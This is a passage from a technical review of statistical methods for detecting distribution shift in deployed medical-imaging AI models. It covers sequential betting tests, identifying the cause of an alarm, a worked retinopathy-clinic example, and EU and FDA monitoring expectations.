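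Taken literally, this argument would void every validation result, because no two clinics have exactly the same mix and a test with enough images would detect the difference. A manufacturer needs to decide in advance how large a change matters, just as Dolin and colleagues require a tolerance for performance. The ceiling on harm described earlier can help with this decision. A shift that moves 2% of the probability can lower accuracy by at most two points, unless the labels have changed their meaning.

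Kore and colleagues argue, more practically, that when diagnoses are slow or expensive, a clinic can use the image test to decide when to pay for them. In the camera example, about 95 diagnoses would usually be enough to confirm a fall from 93% to 79%. If the alarm turned out to be false or harmless, the clinic would have paid only for some labelling, which is much cheaper than withdrawing the model.

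Kore and colleagues also point out that performance monitoring can go wrong after a shift. Suppose a hospital checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women, because that was once its mix of patients. The model makes 7 errors on the men and 2 on the women, an error rate of 9%. If the mix then reverses to 90% women, the real error rate is about 19%, but the monthly sample still gives 9%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its counts.) An image test could reveal that the sample is out of date. Monitoring can also go wrong when software extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes to use as labels, because a change in the patients may change how the notes are written and make the labels less accurate.

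When an alarm comes from a change in the features but not the outputs, Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner settings, image processing and image sources. They recommend recalibrating the model or going back to an earlier version only if there is further evidence, such as new diagnoses or a change in a signal tied to the outputs.

Concept shift never sets off an image test, so a clinic that waits for an alarm before collecting diagnoses will not find it. To detect it, the clinic has to label a random sample of its images regularly, even when no other monitor has raised an alarm. At 20 photographs a week, it would take about five weeks to collect the 95 diagnoses needed to detect a fall as large as the one in the camera example.

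## Keeping false alarms under control in continuous use

Koch and colleagues estimated false alarm rates from single tests, each on a fresh random draw of images. A hospital would instead test every week for years, on whatever images arrive. If each weekly test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 52 × 0.05 = 2.6.

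In practice the tests are not independent, because they all use the same reference set. If the test compares average scores and the reference set is as large as one week's images, the expected number of false alarms is still 2.6. But the chance of at least one falls to about 63%, because the alarms are concentrated in fewer hospitals. A hospital whose reference average is two standard errors too high should expect about 11 false alarms a year.

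A Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests lowers each test's significance level to about 0.1%. A classifier test then needs about 2.5 times as many images to keep the same power, and the correction covers only one year.

Retesting all the images collected so far each week also produces too many false alarms. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial that finds nothing with 100 participants and tests again with 200. The second p-value is invalid because the sample size depended on the first result. For a simple two-sided test of an average at the 5% level, testing twice this way raises the false alarm rate to about 8%, and testing 50 times raises it to about 32%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

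### Images that belong together

Suppose each patient contributes four photographs, about as many as in EyePACS, and the scores that the test compares have a correlation of 0.5 between any two photographs from the same patient. The average score over many patients then has 2.5 times the variance it would have if the photographs were independent. A test that shuffles single photographs treats them as independent, so its false alarm rate is more than 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

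The remedy is to keep each patient's images together when shuffling, much as Roschewitz and colleagues kept the images from each mammography exam together. They also kept only one exam per patient, but a clinic would have to watch for patients who return in later weeks.

Photographs from the same day may also share an operator, a lamp or a smudge on the lens. Rabanser and colleagues left the correlation between neighbouring images in a stream as an open problem. Shuffling whole days instead of single images is a partial remedy. Five reference days and five new ones can be relabelled in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. This still treats the days as interchangeable, which is wrong if the mix of patients changes with the seasons.

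Dolin and colleagues object to conformal methods, a family of sequential tests described below, because those methods require interchangeable data and hospital data are correlated by time, site and treatment. The same objection applies equally to the two-sample tests they recommend. Dolin and colleagues assume that images are independent within each period but not across periods. If the two periods also have the same distribution, all the images are interchangeable.

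### Choosing the reference set

A clinic's patients and cameras will rarely match the validation data exactly. With enough images, a test against the validation data will raise an alarm in the first week and in most weeks after that. These alarms are correct, but they don't show whether anything has changed since the clinic began using the model.

The clinic could instead use its own first few weeks of images as the reference set. Later alarms would then indicate a change at the clinic, but this approach hides any problem present from the start. In the earlier camera example, a local reference set would contain as many poor photographs as the later images, so the test would detect no shift, even though the model was already 14 points less accurate than at validation. The clinic should therefore check the model against some new diagnoses before it adopts a local reference.

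A reference set that moves forward in time, such as last month's images, also hides slow changes. Suppose the share of poor photographs rises by one percentage point a month. Even if a network recognises these photographs perfectly, a classifier test needs about 62,000 held-out images to detect one month's change with 80% power. With a fixed reference set, the change after two years is 24 points, and the test needs about 110 held-out images to detect it.

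### Differences too small to matter

A two-sample test can detect a difference even between supposedly random splits of one dataset, as Rabanser and colleagues found with the sixes in MNIST's official training and test sets. The test correctly rejected P = Q, although the difference was harmless.

A busy clinic will also eventually detect trivial differences. At 100 images a day, it collects its half of the 62,000 images in about ten months. It could then detect a one-point rise in the share of poor photographs, which in the camera example lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points.

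One solution is to test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance. Dolin and colleagues do this for the model's performance, but their null hypothesis for the data is still exact equality. The classifier test can be adapted in the same way. As explained earlier, a shift that moves a share d of the total probability limits a network's accuracy to ½ + d/2. For a tolerance of 10%, the hypotheses are therefore

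H₀: d ≤ 0.10 and H₁: d > 0.10,

and the clinic raises an alarm only if the network's accuracy is significantly above 55%. With 1,000 held-out images, half from each side, the accuracy has to exceed 57.6%, compared with 52.6% in the ordinary test. The threshold has to come from the binomial distribution, because shuffling the tags assumes that the distributions are identical.

This version needs many more images. If the network recognises poor photographs perfectly, a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 270 held-out images to detect with the ordinary test and about 2,500 with the tolerance. Even then, the absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the shift is within the tolerance.

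### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets the clinic look at the results after every image without raising the false alarm rate. Most of the recent versions use a betting game in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. If that hypothesis is true, every bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large gain is evidence of a shift.

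By Ville's inequality, if every bet is fair given everything that came before, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false alarm rate, the clinic raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The limit holds because if more than one gambler in 20 could reach 20 and stop there, the average wealth across all gamblers would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit covers the whole life of the monitor, so statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

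In one form of classifier test, a fair coin decides in each round whether the next image comes from the reference set or the clinic, and a network guesses which. The gambler bets 20% of the current wealth that the guess is right, so a correct guess multiplies that wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time and the average multiplier is exactly 1.

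Now suppose there is a shift and the network is right 60% of the time. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201

per image. To reach 20 it has to grow by ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 150 images at this rate, half of them from the clinic. Luck makes a large difference. Half of all runs reach 20 within about 120 images, and four in five within about 220. A single test planned in advance needs about 150 images for the same 80% power, so the freedom to look at any time costs roughly half as many images again.

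These figures assume that the network is already trained and that the gambler knows which bet gives the fastest growth, which is 20% when accuracy is 60%. A real monitor has to train the network and learn the size of the bet as it runs.

Related images can still cause false alarms when betting is used. A network that has trained on one of a patient's photographs may recognise the next, so the wealth could grow without any shift. Each coin flip should therefore select a whole patient, with one bet per patient.

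The game also uses up the reference set. Once the network has trained on a reference image, it may recognise that image the next time, so each round needs a new one. If the clinic sends 100 images a day, the game uses about 100 reference images a day, or 36,500 a year.

### Sequential tests on images

*Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) adapts the classifier test to a stream without using bets. At each step, a network predicts the origin of a new source image and a new target image, then trains on both. Because it predicts before it trains, the method doesn't need to set images aside for testing, and it can keep training a single network instead of starting again for every batch. It raises an alarm when an exact confidence interval for the network's recent accuracy excludes 50%.

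In one experiment, Jang and colleagues used ImageNet images of 60 dog breeds as the source, then switched to 60 other breeds. They set the false alarm rate at 1% and checked for a shift after every ten images. Their online method needed 190 shifted images to reach an 80% detection rate. A version that held out every second image for testing needed 720. A deep kernel test needed 180, but its false alarm rate was about 2%, twice the intended level. When the share of new breeds rose gradually, the online method needed 620 images and the deep kernel test 790. None of the other five methods reached 80%.

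The 1% limit applies to each check separately. At 100 images a day, the clinic would make 3,650 checks a year. Jang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of about 0.8% late in the unshifted period. At that rate, about 29 of the clinic's yearly checks would give a false alarm. These false alarms would tend to cluster, because successive checks share many images.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) built a kernel test that bets, so its limit covers all steps together. As Xu and colleagues describe it, each round takes one source image x and one target image y. The wealth is multiplied by

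1 + λ [f(x) − f(y)],

where λ is the size of the bet and f is a function, learned from earlier rounds, that tends to be higher on source images than on target images. If the distributions are the same, f(x) − f(y) averages zero and the bet is fair.

The choice of λ affects only the speed of detection. Many methods choose the value that would have worked best in earlier rounds, but f was still crude in the first of those rounds. Pandeva and colleagues (2024) are among those who instead estimate how fast the wealth will grow. Xu and colleagues make this estimate by leaving out each past pair in turn, relearning f from the rest, and measuring how well it does on the missing pair. Their tests were more powerful than earlier betting strategies on various real and synthetic problems. However, their method assumes that the stream has the same distribution throughout, so it suits a clinic whose images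 may be different from the start better than one whose images may change after two years.

### Comparing with a fixed reference set

Conformal test martingales, another family of sequential tests, reduce each image to a single score, such as the task model's uncertainty. They rank each new score among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A hypothetical gambler bets that the ranks will be too high or too low.

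In the standard version, each new score joins the pool for later comparisons. After a shift, the pool gradually fills with shifted scores, and new ones stop looking unusual. The problem is worst when the shift comes early. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran such tests 50 times on simulated prevalence shifts. When the shift was present from the first observation, the stream never changed, so the wealth did not grow. When it came soon after deployment, only a few runs detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

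Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this contamination, but if the reference scores happen to be a little low, new scores will keep ranking high and the gambler can profit even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues (2026) proposed a penalty on every bet to cover the possible error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference images, the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to move more than about 0.04 from 0.5 before the gambler can profit.

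Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the penalty with the exact probability of each rank. Suppose there are three reference scores, which leave four gaps for a new score to fall into. Without a shift, the first new score has a probability of 1/4 for each gap. If it falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score has a probability of 2/5 for the top gap and 1/5 for each of the others. In general, with n reference scores, the probability of gap j at step t is

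(1 + number of earlier new scores in gap j) / (n + t).

The gambler profits only by predicting the ranks better than this formula does. An unusual reference set therefore gives the gambler no advantage, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

The guarantee for Shaer and colleagues' method is weaker. It limits false alarms to α only if the reference set is not too unusual, and the chance of drawing one that is too unusual is at most δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, as in some of their experiments, the overall false-alarm limit is 14.5%. Kuang and Xia tried the method on unshifted data consisting only of zeros and ones, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The guarantee holds only when no scores are tied, so it doesn't cover this example, but a confident classifier could easily produce many tied scores of exactly 1.

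Kuang and Xia compared the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage such as blur and noise. The score was the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions. The table gives the number of damaged images needed for an 80% detection rate at the highest level of damage:

| Clean reference images | Exact probabilities | Growing pool | Fixed set with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
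| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The size of the penalty explains the last column. With only 20 reference images, the average rank would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.8 before a bet could yield a gain. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the method with exact probabilities needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than the method with the penalty.

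All three methods in the table bet on whether scores have become generally higher or lower. In simulations where the scores only became more spread out, they almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while a version that bets on the spread detected it nearly every time. But no bet on the ranks can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the score unchanged, which is also the weakness of the output test.

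A small reference set also limits what any such test can detect, however long it runs, because new images provide no more information about the source. For normally distributed scores, Kuang and Xia prove that a shift of μ standard deviations has a detection probability of at most

Φ(√n |μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

With 100 reference images, a test at the 5% level has at most a 64% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 reference images, that limit is close to 100%.

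### Shifts that come late

A monitor can become slow to react after a long run without a shift. In the earlier classifier example, the gambler who bets 20% on coin tosses loses an average of 2% of the wealth per image on the logarithmic scale. After 1,000 unchanged images, the typical wealth is about one billionth. If a shift then occurs, the wealth takes about 1,160 images to reach 20, instead of 150.

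*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, each with a different starting time. Each gambler places no bets before its starting time, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The combined wealth still starts at 1, and Ville's inequality still applies. But this gambler has only a small share of the initial money, so its wealth must grow more to raise an alarm. For a shift after t₀ unchanged images, the extra growth needed in log wealth is about ln t₀ plus a smaller term. When t₀ is 1,000, ln t₀ is 6.9, which adds about 340 images in the classifier example.

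They tested this idea on the version with a fixed reference set and a penalty, using synthetic data and damaged ImageNet photographs. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, the new method detected it two to five times as fast as earlier methods. It has the same guarantee as Shaer and colleagues' method, including the exception for unusual reference sets.

The newer result shows that a test can limit false alarms over all steps and still guarantee detection of a late shift, at least for shifts large enough to overcome the penalty. Jang and colleagues had argued that this was impossible. But Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that the delay of any test with such a limit must grow at least in proportion to ln t₀, even when both distributions are known exactly.

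### Accepting an occasional false alarm

A hospital may need only a minimum average run length (the expected number of images before a false alarm), which is a weaker guarantee than one that lasts forever. At 100 images a day, a minimum of 20,000 images means an average of at least 200 days between false alarms. A false alarm will eventually happen, but the monitor does not have to become slower to detect shifts the longer it runs.

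*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested both guarantees on three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, the average detection delay was 116 to 190 observations. With a minimum average run length of 20,000 instead, the delay was 12% to 18% shorter.

WATCH is also designed to ignore mild shifts. Its main monitor ranks the model's errors. A second monitor uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones. If this reweighting accounts for the new errors, WATCH raises no alarm.

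Prinster and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness. When slightly fewer than half the photographs had the mildest alteration, a standard conformal test raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH also raised no alarm when 60% of the photographs had a medium alteration, but it raised one when 70% had the strongest alteration. These results are averages of only five runs.

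The main monitor needs correct labels for the new images, so a clinic without diagnoses could use only the second monitor, which does not distinguish mild shifts from harmful ones. The main monitor's guarantee also assumes accurate reweighting. Early versions of the paper left out another condition, and the authors later published a counterexample with three observations. The correction does not affect their experiments.

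### Monitoring many clinics at once

A manufacturer that runs weekly tests at 200 clinics, each at the 5% level, should expect ten false alarms a week. It can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend SAFFRON and e-BH for this.

The e-BH method works directly with the wealth from betting tests. With K clinics and a target false discovery rate of α, it finds the largest k for which at least k clinics have a wealth of K/(kα) or more, and raises an alarm at the k clinics with the most wealth. For 200 clinics and a rate of 5%, a clinic needs a wealth of 4,000 to set off an alarm alone, but 400 each is enough if ten clinics change together. The method is still valid when the clinics' results are correlated, for example because they share the manufacturer's reference set.

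## Finding the cause of an alarm

When a test rejects P = Q, the manufacturer learns only that the clinic's images differ somehow from the reference set. The cause could be a dirty lens, a new camera, older patients or a rise in disease, and each calls for a different response. Staff can clean a lens in a minute, but a new camera may mean months of retraining, and a harmless change in the patients may need no response. Without knowing the cause, the manufacturer must choose between suspending a model that may be working well and ignoring the alarm. Counting recorded attributes avoids much of this problem because each alarm is linked to a particular attribute.

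Dolin and colleagues raise a similar objection to Bayesian change-point detection, which estimates when a change occurred but not where. They argue that two-sample tests do better. An ordinary kernel test produces only a statistic and a p-value, so it does not highlight the feature regions behind a difference, although they write that kernel tests do. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes deep two-sample tests as black boxes for this reason. However, further analysis of the same images can narrow down the cause.

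### Separating prevalence shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure for working out which kind of shift has taken place. It needs no diagnoses from the clinic, but it does need them for the reference set, where the manufacturer already has them from validation. It starts once their combined feature and output test has raised an alarm:

1. Use the task model's predictions to estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new images.
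2. Resample the reference set so that the diagnoses occur in those proportions.
3. Repeat the kernel test on the encoder's features, with the resampled reference set. If the difference is no longer significant, conclude that the shift was a prevalence shift.
4. If the features still differ, conclude that there is covariate shift, and repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, conclude that prevalence changed too (a mixed shift). Otherwise, conclude that there is covariate shift alone.

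The estimate in step 1 reverses the earlier calculation for a grader that catches 80% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients has the disease, the grader flags 0.10 + 0.70π of them. At a clinic where it flags 24%, the estimated prevalence is therefore (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%. If prevalence was 10% in the source data, the resampled reference set would contain twice the original share of diseased eyes. If only prevalence had changed, this set would match the clinic's images.

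Roschewitz and colleagues use a more refined estimate, by Wen and colleagues (2024), that works with the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Let wᵢ be the new prevalence of diagnosis i divided by the old one, and let p̂(i | x) be the model's probability of diagnosis i for image x. The method searches for the ratios that bring

(1/m) Σₓ [ p̂(i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p̂(j | x) ]

as close as possible to the old prevalence of every diagnosis i, where the outer sum covers the m new images. In a pure prevalence shift, the inner sum estimates how much more common an image like x has become, so dividing by it undoes the shift. (The paper prints the definition of w upside down, but its formulas only work with this version.)

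Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each test 200 times. They counted a missed shift as a wrong answer.

| Simulated shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% on average |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% on average |
| Mix of scanners or source datasets | 500 (mammograms: 250 exams) | 89% on average |
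| Proportion of women (chest X-rays) | 500 | over 90% for all but one size of shift |
| Prevalence and proportion of women | 1,000 | 97% and 75% in two chest X-ray datasets |
| Prevalence and mix of scanners or datasets | 1,000 | 100% retina, 79% mammograms, 77% chest |

They conclude that 500 new images are enough for an accuracy above 80% across all shifts and datasets. That is too optimistic for mixed shifts, where three of the five results are below 80% even with 1,000 images.

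The procedure also treats a non-significant result in step 3 as evidence that the features match. With few images, the feature test may miss a covariate shift. If the output test raised the alarm, the procedure will then attribute it to prevalence shift, whatever the real cause. A false alarm from the output test would usually lead to the same conclusion. Identifying a shift reliably can therefore take more images than detecting it.

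### How a wrong diagnosis leads to a harmful correction

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for one kind of shift can do serious damage when the cause is another. Suppose a new camera blurs small lesions, so that the grader catches only 50% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 8% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, the grader now flags 12.2% of them all. From that rate, the formula above estimates a prevalence of only 3%.

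The usual correction for prevalence shift multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here 0.29. If the grader gave an eye a 50% probability of disease, the correction lowers it to 23%. If the clinic refers patients at 50%, an eye now needs an original score of 77% to be referred, so the grader, which was already missing half the disease, misses more.

The identification procedure might not prevent this mistake. The features would still differ after the resampling, so step 4 would correctly detect covariate shift. But the lower estimate of prevalence could make the outputs match, and the procedure would then identify a mixed shift even though prevalence never changed. Diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen patients would usually expose the error, because about ten of them would have the disease instead of three.

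The opposite mistake is to correct for a new scanner when the disease has become more common. Some of these corrections adjust the model's outputs until they match their old distribution. If the disease has doubled and the grader flags 24% of patients instead of 17%, such a correction would remove the flag from nearly a third of the flagged patients.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that even when their procedure correctly identifies covariate shift, it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population, because both change the images. They suggest adding metadata to separate the two. The procedure also has no category for concept shift.

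### Looking at the most telling images

Staff can sometimes find the cause by looking at the photographs. A classifier test gives every held-out image a probability of coming from the target, so staff can sort the clinic's images by this probability and inspect the highest-ranked ones. Rabanser and colleagues proposed labelling such images to check whether the shift is harmful, but the images may also suggest a cause. An experienced photographer may notice within minutes that a haze, a tint or a black border keeps appearing in the most target-like images and is absent from the most source-like ones.

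This works best when the new images are of an unfamiliar kind. Suppose instead that photographs of adequate quality rise from 40% to 55%. If both samples are the same size, an adequate photograph then has a 0.55/(0.55 + 0.40) = 58% chance of coming from the target. A well-calibrated network can't be more confident than that, and the order among the adequate photographs is mostly noise. Staff could easily mistake an accidental feature of the top few for the cause.

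A sensible precaution is to write down the suspected feature, then count it in fresh random samples of the reference and new images without knowing which set each image comes from. If the feature's frequency rose from 40% to 55%, about 170 images from each set would give an 80% chance of confirming the change. Inspection also fails when people cannot see the difference. For example, they could not tell from retinal photographs that a clinic now sees only women.

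Javanbakhat and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find the images and regions behind a difference. Their test passes each image through a fixed encoder and compares the average features of the two samples:

S = nm/(n + m) · ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖²,

where n and m are the sample sizes, and μ_X and μ_Y are the average feature vectors. An image's influence score is the amount by which S falls when they leave that image out. For the six blur scores in the earlier permutation example, S is 0.48. Without the sharpest source photograph, it is 0.30, so that photograph has an influence of 0.18. Without the blurriest source photograph, S rises to 0.51. This photograph has an influence of −0.03 because it makes the two groups more alike.

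The method also produces heat maps. Each feature map in the encoder's last convolutional layer shows where a particular visual pattern appears. Javanbakhat and colleagues calculate how sensitive S is to each map, weight the maps by their average sensitivities, add them together, and keep the positive part. Bright areas contribute most to the difference between the groups.

One test of the influence scores used 200 healthy retinal photographs and 200 with retinopathy. The p-value rose as the highest-scoring images were removed. This is weak evidence, because the score itself measures how much S falls when an image is removed. Better evidence is that scores tended to rise with disease severity, which the method had no information about. Mild cases often had negative scores, as they look much like healthy eyes. Some of the outliers were poor-quality photographs.

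One set of heat maps came from comparing brain scans of people with a shrunken hippocampus, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, with scans of people whose hippocampus had kept its volume. Each group had 918 image slices. The maps highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it. In a simpler experiment with drawn shapes, the maps highlighted the corners of squares and the curves of ellipses.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the difference in advance and judged the heat maps by eye. They did not test the method on a change at a clinic, where the cause would be unknown. A heat map should be most useful for a local change, such as a smudge on the lens. A new camera may alter the colour or noise of the whole image, and a bright patch on the map would then be little help in finding the cause.

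### Returning to the records

A clinic that monitors images without metadata can still consult its records after an alarm. Image files often contain the camera model, its settings and the date, which take almost no work to compare. For attributes that nobody records, such as image quality or a second eye disease, staff can grade a small sample. If they compare ten attributes, they should correct for ten tests, or they may blame the wrong one.

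New diagnoses are especially useful at this stage. If prevalence has doubled from 10% to 20%, diagnoses for about 85 patients give an 80% chance of confirming the change. Dolin and colleagues also suggest comparing images within each diagnosis, because a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect how images with the same diagnosis look. This requires enough labelled images for each diagnosis, which are difficult to get for a rare disease. They say that finding the patients most affected by a fall in performance is an open problem.

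Cook and colleagues describe a search through the records at the Mayo Clinic. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain on CT scans often crashed without producing a result. Specialists then had to do the work from scratch, and the median time rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each crash seemed unique when staff reported it. The team did not find that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners until it put the cases together in its 2024 annual review.

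But other scans from the same machines caused no trouble. The crashes were associated with very large images and very thin slices, which these scanners often produce. The team stopped sending most such scans to the algorithm and developed a new model for the new scanners. If it had blamed the type of scanner and looked no further, it might have excluded many scans that the algorithm could handle. However, the search began with crashes, which are much easier to notice than wrong diagnoses, and not with a statistical alarm about the images.

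### One investigation from alarm to decision

Suppose a retinopathy clinic with two cameras, A and B, sends the manufacturer 500 photographs a week, one per patient. The grader was 93% accurate at validation, and the manufacturer accepts a fall of up to five percentage points. After months without an alarm, the weekly test raises one two weeks in a row, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The identification procedure estimates prevalence at about 10%, as before, but the features still differ after resampling, which suggests covariate shift. The most target-like photographs have a milky haze. A technician who doesn't know where each photograph comes from then finds haze in 40 of 100 random clinic photographs and 10 of 100 reference photographs.

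The file headers show that camera B took 35 of the 40 hazy photographs. Most of these date from after staff changed their lens-cleaning product, a change recorded in the clinic's log. The manufacturer now has a likely cause, but it still doesn't know whether the haze affects the grader.

A specialist therefore grades 50 hazy photographs and 50 clear ones from the clinic. The model is right on 37 of the hazy ones (74%) and 48 of the clear ones (96%). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Since 40% of the clinic's photographs are hazy, the model's estimated accuracy there is 0.4 × 74% + 0.6 × 96% = 87%, six percentage points below its validation accuracy.

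The margin of error is about six points either way, so the fall may not exceed the tolerance. If true accuracy were 87%, a direct test of whether it had dropped below 88% would need about 6,700 diagnoses. But the manufacturer can act without that test, because the model clearly does worse on hazy photographs and the remedy is cheap.

The clinic cleans the lens and goes back to the old product. It also asks a specialist to check the hazy photographs that the model had cleared, since some of those patients may have untreated disease. The manufacturer leaves the model unchanged. The following week, the technician finds haze in about 10% of photographs again, and the test raises no alarm.

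If the photographs had looked normal and the records had matched, the manufacturer could still have labelled a random sample. It would then have had to decide what to do based on the model's performance on that sample, without knowing what caused the alarm.

### What regulators expect

Koch and colleagues describe how such an investigation could fit into the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. Article 83 requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its life, and Article 84 covers the plan for doing so. Under that plan, an alarm would lead the manufacturer to look for the cause, check whether the device was still within its intended use, and update its assessment of benefits and risks.

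Not every shift would need correction, but if one did, the manufacturer would have to inform the authorities and the notified body, an organisation that certifies devices. Koch and colleagues also propose that the manufacturer document every detected shift, with the results of the investigation, in the reports under Articles 85 and 86. The duties they cite are general, and none specifically requires a test on images. Their proposal also adds work for each false alarm, which the manufacturer would have to investigate and document.

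The position is less settled in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months. The FDA had put it on a lower-priority list for the previous fiscal year.

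Between the two announcements, the FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how companies and hospitals monitor AI devices, including how they detect changes in inputs and outputs and what triggers a closer evaluation. The FDA said the request was neither draft nor final guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

Even after a manufacturer finds the cause, American rules generally require a new submission to change an approved device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer might use such a plan to agree in advance on how it would recalibrate a model after a prevalence shift. Diagnosing the shift correctly would then matter even more, because the correction could follow quickly.

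Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans they did not disclose.

Reports of harm are a poor substitute for monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found much of the information missing or inaccurate. Risks from unrepresentative training and validation data, which are the risks most relevant to distribution shift, did not appear in the database.

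### What hospitals monitor

The Mayo Clinic's algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Staff track scanner settings, patient demographics, how often each algorithm runs and fails and, for some algorithms, whether radiologists accept the results. The system raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. Users also report errors and give feedback once a year.

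An unusual number can have an ordinary explanation, such as user error. The team traced a jump in interactions with one algorithm's results to a new user who was handling them by mistake while working with another algorithm. No test on images would have detected this, because the images had not changed.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried a broader system at two British hospital trusts. The system monitors the images, the AI's outputs and how often clinicians agree with the AI. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on old images, and some of them work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

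For the images, FAMOS uses features from a ready-made encoder and looks for individual outliers. It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust. The paper reports that 90% of these had real quality problems, though its breakdown covers only 66 of the 78 (85%). The number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the threshold is slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores and would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. FAMOS is also poorly suited to detecting subgroup shift because it scores images one at a time.

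For the outputs, FAMOS predicts how often the AI should report each finding, given the patients' ages and sexes, and accumulates evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. It raised three signals for one product and a single signal for the other. Luis and colleagues did not correct for testing many findings, so some of these signals may be due to chance.

Four clinicians at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the AI stayed steady at one trust and rose from about 70% to 83% at the other, according to the fitted model. The clinicians may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues could not tell which without correct diagnoses. If the clinicians had stopped checking carefully, high agreement could hide a fall in the AI's accuracy.

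Neither Mayo's system nor FAMOS runs a two-sample test on whole collections of images. The FAMOS platform also kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. At the second trust, this period ended before the researchers extracted the data, so they could not analyse the images or outputs there. Under the same rule, the manufacturer in the retinopathy example could not have traced the start of the haze if it had begun looking more than a month later.
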